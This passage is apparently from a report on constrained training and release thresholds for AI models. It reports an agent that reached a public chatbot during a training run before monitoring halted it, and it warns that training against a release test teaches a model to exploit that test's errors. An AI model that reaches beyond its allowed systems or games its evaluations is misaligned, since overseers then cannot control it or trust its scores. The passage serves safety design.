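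Constrained training can also address risks that arise before any release test. The agent that reached the public chatbot did so during a training run. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. Methods that aim for anytime feasibility try to keep every intermediate model within its limits, but nobody has shown that they can do this for such an agent. Until they can, training agents of this kind requires restrictions and monitoring outside the model.

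Ramirez and colleagues expect a stated limit to improve accountability, and it would also make release decisions easier to examine. Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", but outsiders cannot judge how far it fell short, or whether a later model meets the same bar, without knowing the evaluations and the required scores. A developer could publish one limit and use it both as a training target and as a condition for release. The two measurements should use different prompts and, where possible, different cost models or human judges, because training against the release test's own score would teach the model to exploit the errors that the test is meant to catch.
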